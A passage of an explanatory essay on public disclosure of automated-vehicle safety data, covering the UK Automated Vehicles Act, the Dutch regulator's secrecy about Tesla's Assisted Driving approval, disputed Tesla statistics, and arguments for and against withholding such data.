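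The car's records were enough to establish what had happened. A log of reasons would have added that the car was pulling over because of a side impact. That reason was mistaken, but the log would have recorded it accurately, and engineers would have learned that they needed to improve how the car works out where it has hit someone. But neither record could help regulators who didn't know about the second part of the crash.

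Regulators can reduce this risk by getting the original data directly and by punishing companies that hide it. Once Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force, it will be an offence for a company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they require. The Department for Transport also plans to appoint independent inspectors who will investigate incidents without assigning blame. The inspectors must publish their findings, but companies won't have to follow their recommendations.

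Investigators also have to hear about an incident. Several people who responded to the Department for Transport wanted companies to report every incident, including near misses and cases where the automation switched off. They feared that a car might fail to register a minor incident, or that a company might choose not to report it. Some also wanted an independent party to verify the data.

### The public and Tesla's test results

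The most important current dispute over public disclosure concerns Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly called Full Self-Driving, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026. Grassi, in *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre*, reports that almost a dozen EU countries have since approved it too. According to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), EU governments may vote on wider approval on 15 December 2026. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Grassi adds that a rejection would cancel the national approvals.

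RDW has not published the evidence for its decision. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes RDW's general manager as saying, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." RDW said in April that Tesla's system was safer than other driver-assistance systems, and in June that it was at least as safe. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether RDW changed its assessment or only its wording.

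Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*, published in August 2026, draws on emails between Tesla and RDW that Reuters obtained through a public-records request. In April 2025, a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, and said Tesla could provide no more information until they settled the matter. RDW replied that manufacturers could always ask for an exemption from disclosure.

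RDW told Reuters that it had not withheld anything at Tesla's request and that it made its own decisions about trade secrets. It said it had a duty to protect manufacturer-specific information, but did not explain how its test results or conclusions could reveal such information. Regulators in six other European countries also refused to release data for similar reasons. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor who has helped to write European rules on automated driving, saw no reason why details of the tests couldn't be public. Frank Mutze of the European Transport Safety Council said the public could only trust that the authorities had "done their homework", and that this was not good enough.

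Tesla has publicised its own figures. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that the company gave Swedish and Dutch regulators statistics that independent researchers regard as misleading marketing. The Dutch regulator, RDW, denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data and said it had done its own tests and not relied on Tesla's statistics, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). Norway's road authority, which had seen the Dutch data, told drivers that Tesla's published statistics made the cars look safer than the Dutch data did.

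Tesla later released figures for five European countries between April and August 2026. Reuters reports that cars with the system were involved in 12 collisions, compared with 627 for manually driven vehicles. These counts can't be compared without the distances driven. If the manually driven vehicles covered 52 times as far, both groups crashed at about the same rate. A fair comparison would also have to account for the roads, what counted as a collision, and how often the driver stepped in to prevent one.

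Some regulators have explained their doubts. France's transport minister said the country would not approve the system in its current form because of speeding and weak checks on whether the driver is paying attention. Finland's transport agency said the system often made safer decisions than a human driver, but was concerned about steep, winding roads and about whether drivers could take over safely after a sudden mistake. A driver who knew of Finland's concerns could take control before a mountain road. RDW's statement that the system is at least as safe as others gives no such guidance.

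### The case for secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, since a competitor could copy test scenarios that took years to develop or learn about a car's design from its sensor settings. This justifies withholding source code and some technical documents, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold how far RDW drove the cars, how often a driver had to intervene or what RDW counted as a pass. Where it is unclear whether something is a trade secret, regulators could follow the procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and have an independent body examine it and decide what to release.

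Another argument is that companies will tell regulators less if they expect everything to become public. Tesla's emails show that this can happen. But Tesla needed RDW's approval, so RDW could have refused to proceed without the information. The argument is stronger for near misses that a regulator would never otherwise discover. An employee may be more willing to report a mistake if nobody will use the report to assign blame. Inspectors can protect such reports and still publish their conclusions.

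Published weaknesses can also help people misuse a system. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Someone who knew exactly what made a car stop could use that knowledge to trap a passenger. A company may therefore need to keep a fault secret for the few days it takes to fix. If the fix will take months, however, people near the car need at least a general warning. A warning that the car may brake hard beside cyclists, for example, would do little to help an attacker.

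Video from a car's cameras can identify bystanders who never agreed to appear in it. Investigators may need the original footage, but the public can usually learn what matters from a written account or statistics.

Companies also argue that raw figures mislead people. A city-centre fleet will have more collisions per mile than a motorway fleet, even if it drives better, and other drivers may have caused many of the collisions. Some companies raised this concern with the Department for Transport and wanted the government to combine companies' figures and remove their names.

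The figures do need context, but combining them would hide a dangerous company among safer ones. It would be better to make every company report in the same format, including the distance driven, road type, severity of each collision and software version. Secrecy also doesn't keep misleading figures from the public. In Tesla's case, it left people with the company's own statistics and no official data to compare them with.

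Secrecy can be costly for manufacturers too. One respondent told the department that a lack of data had contributed to higher insurance premiums for electric cars, and wanted automated vehicles to avoid the same problem.
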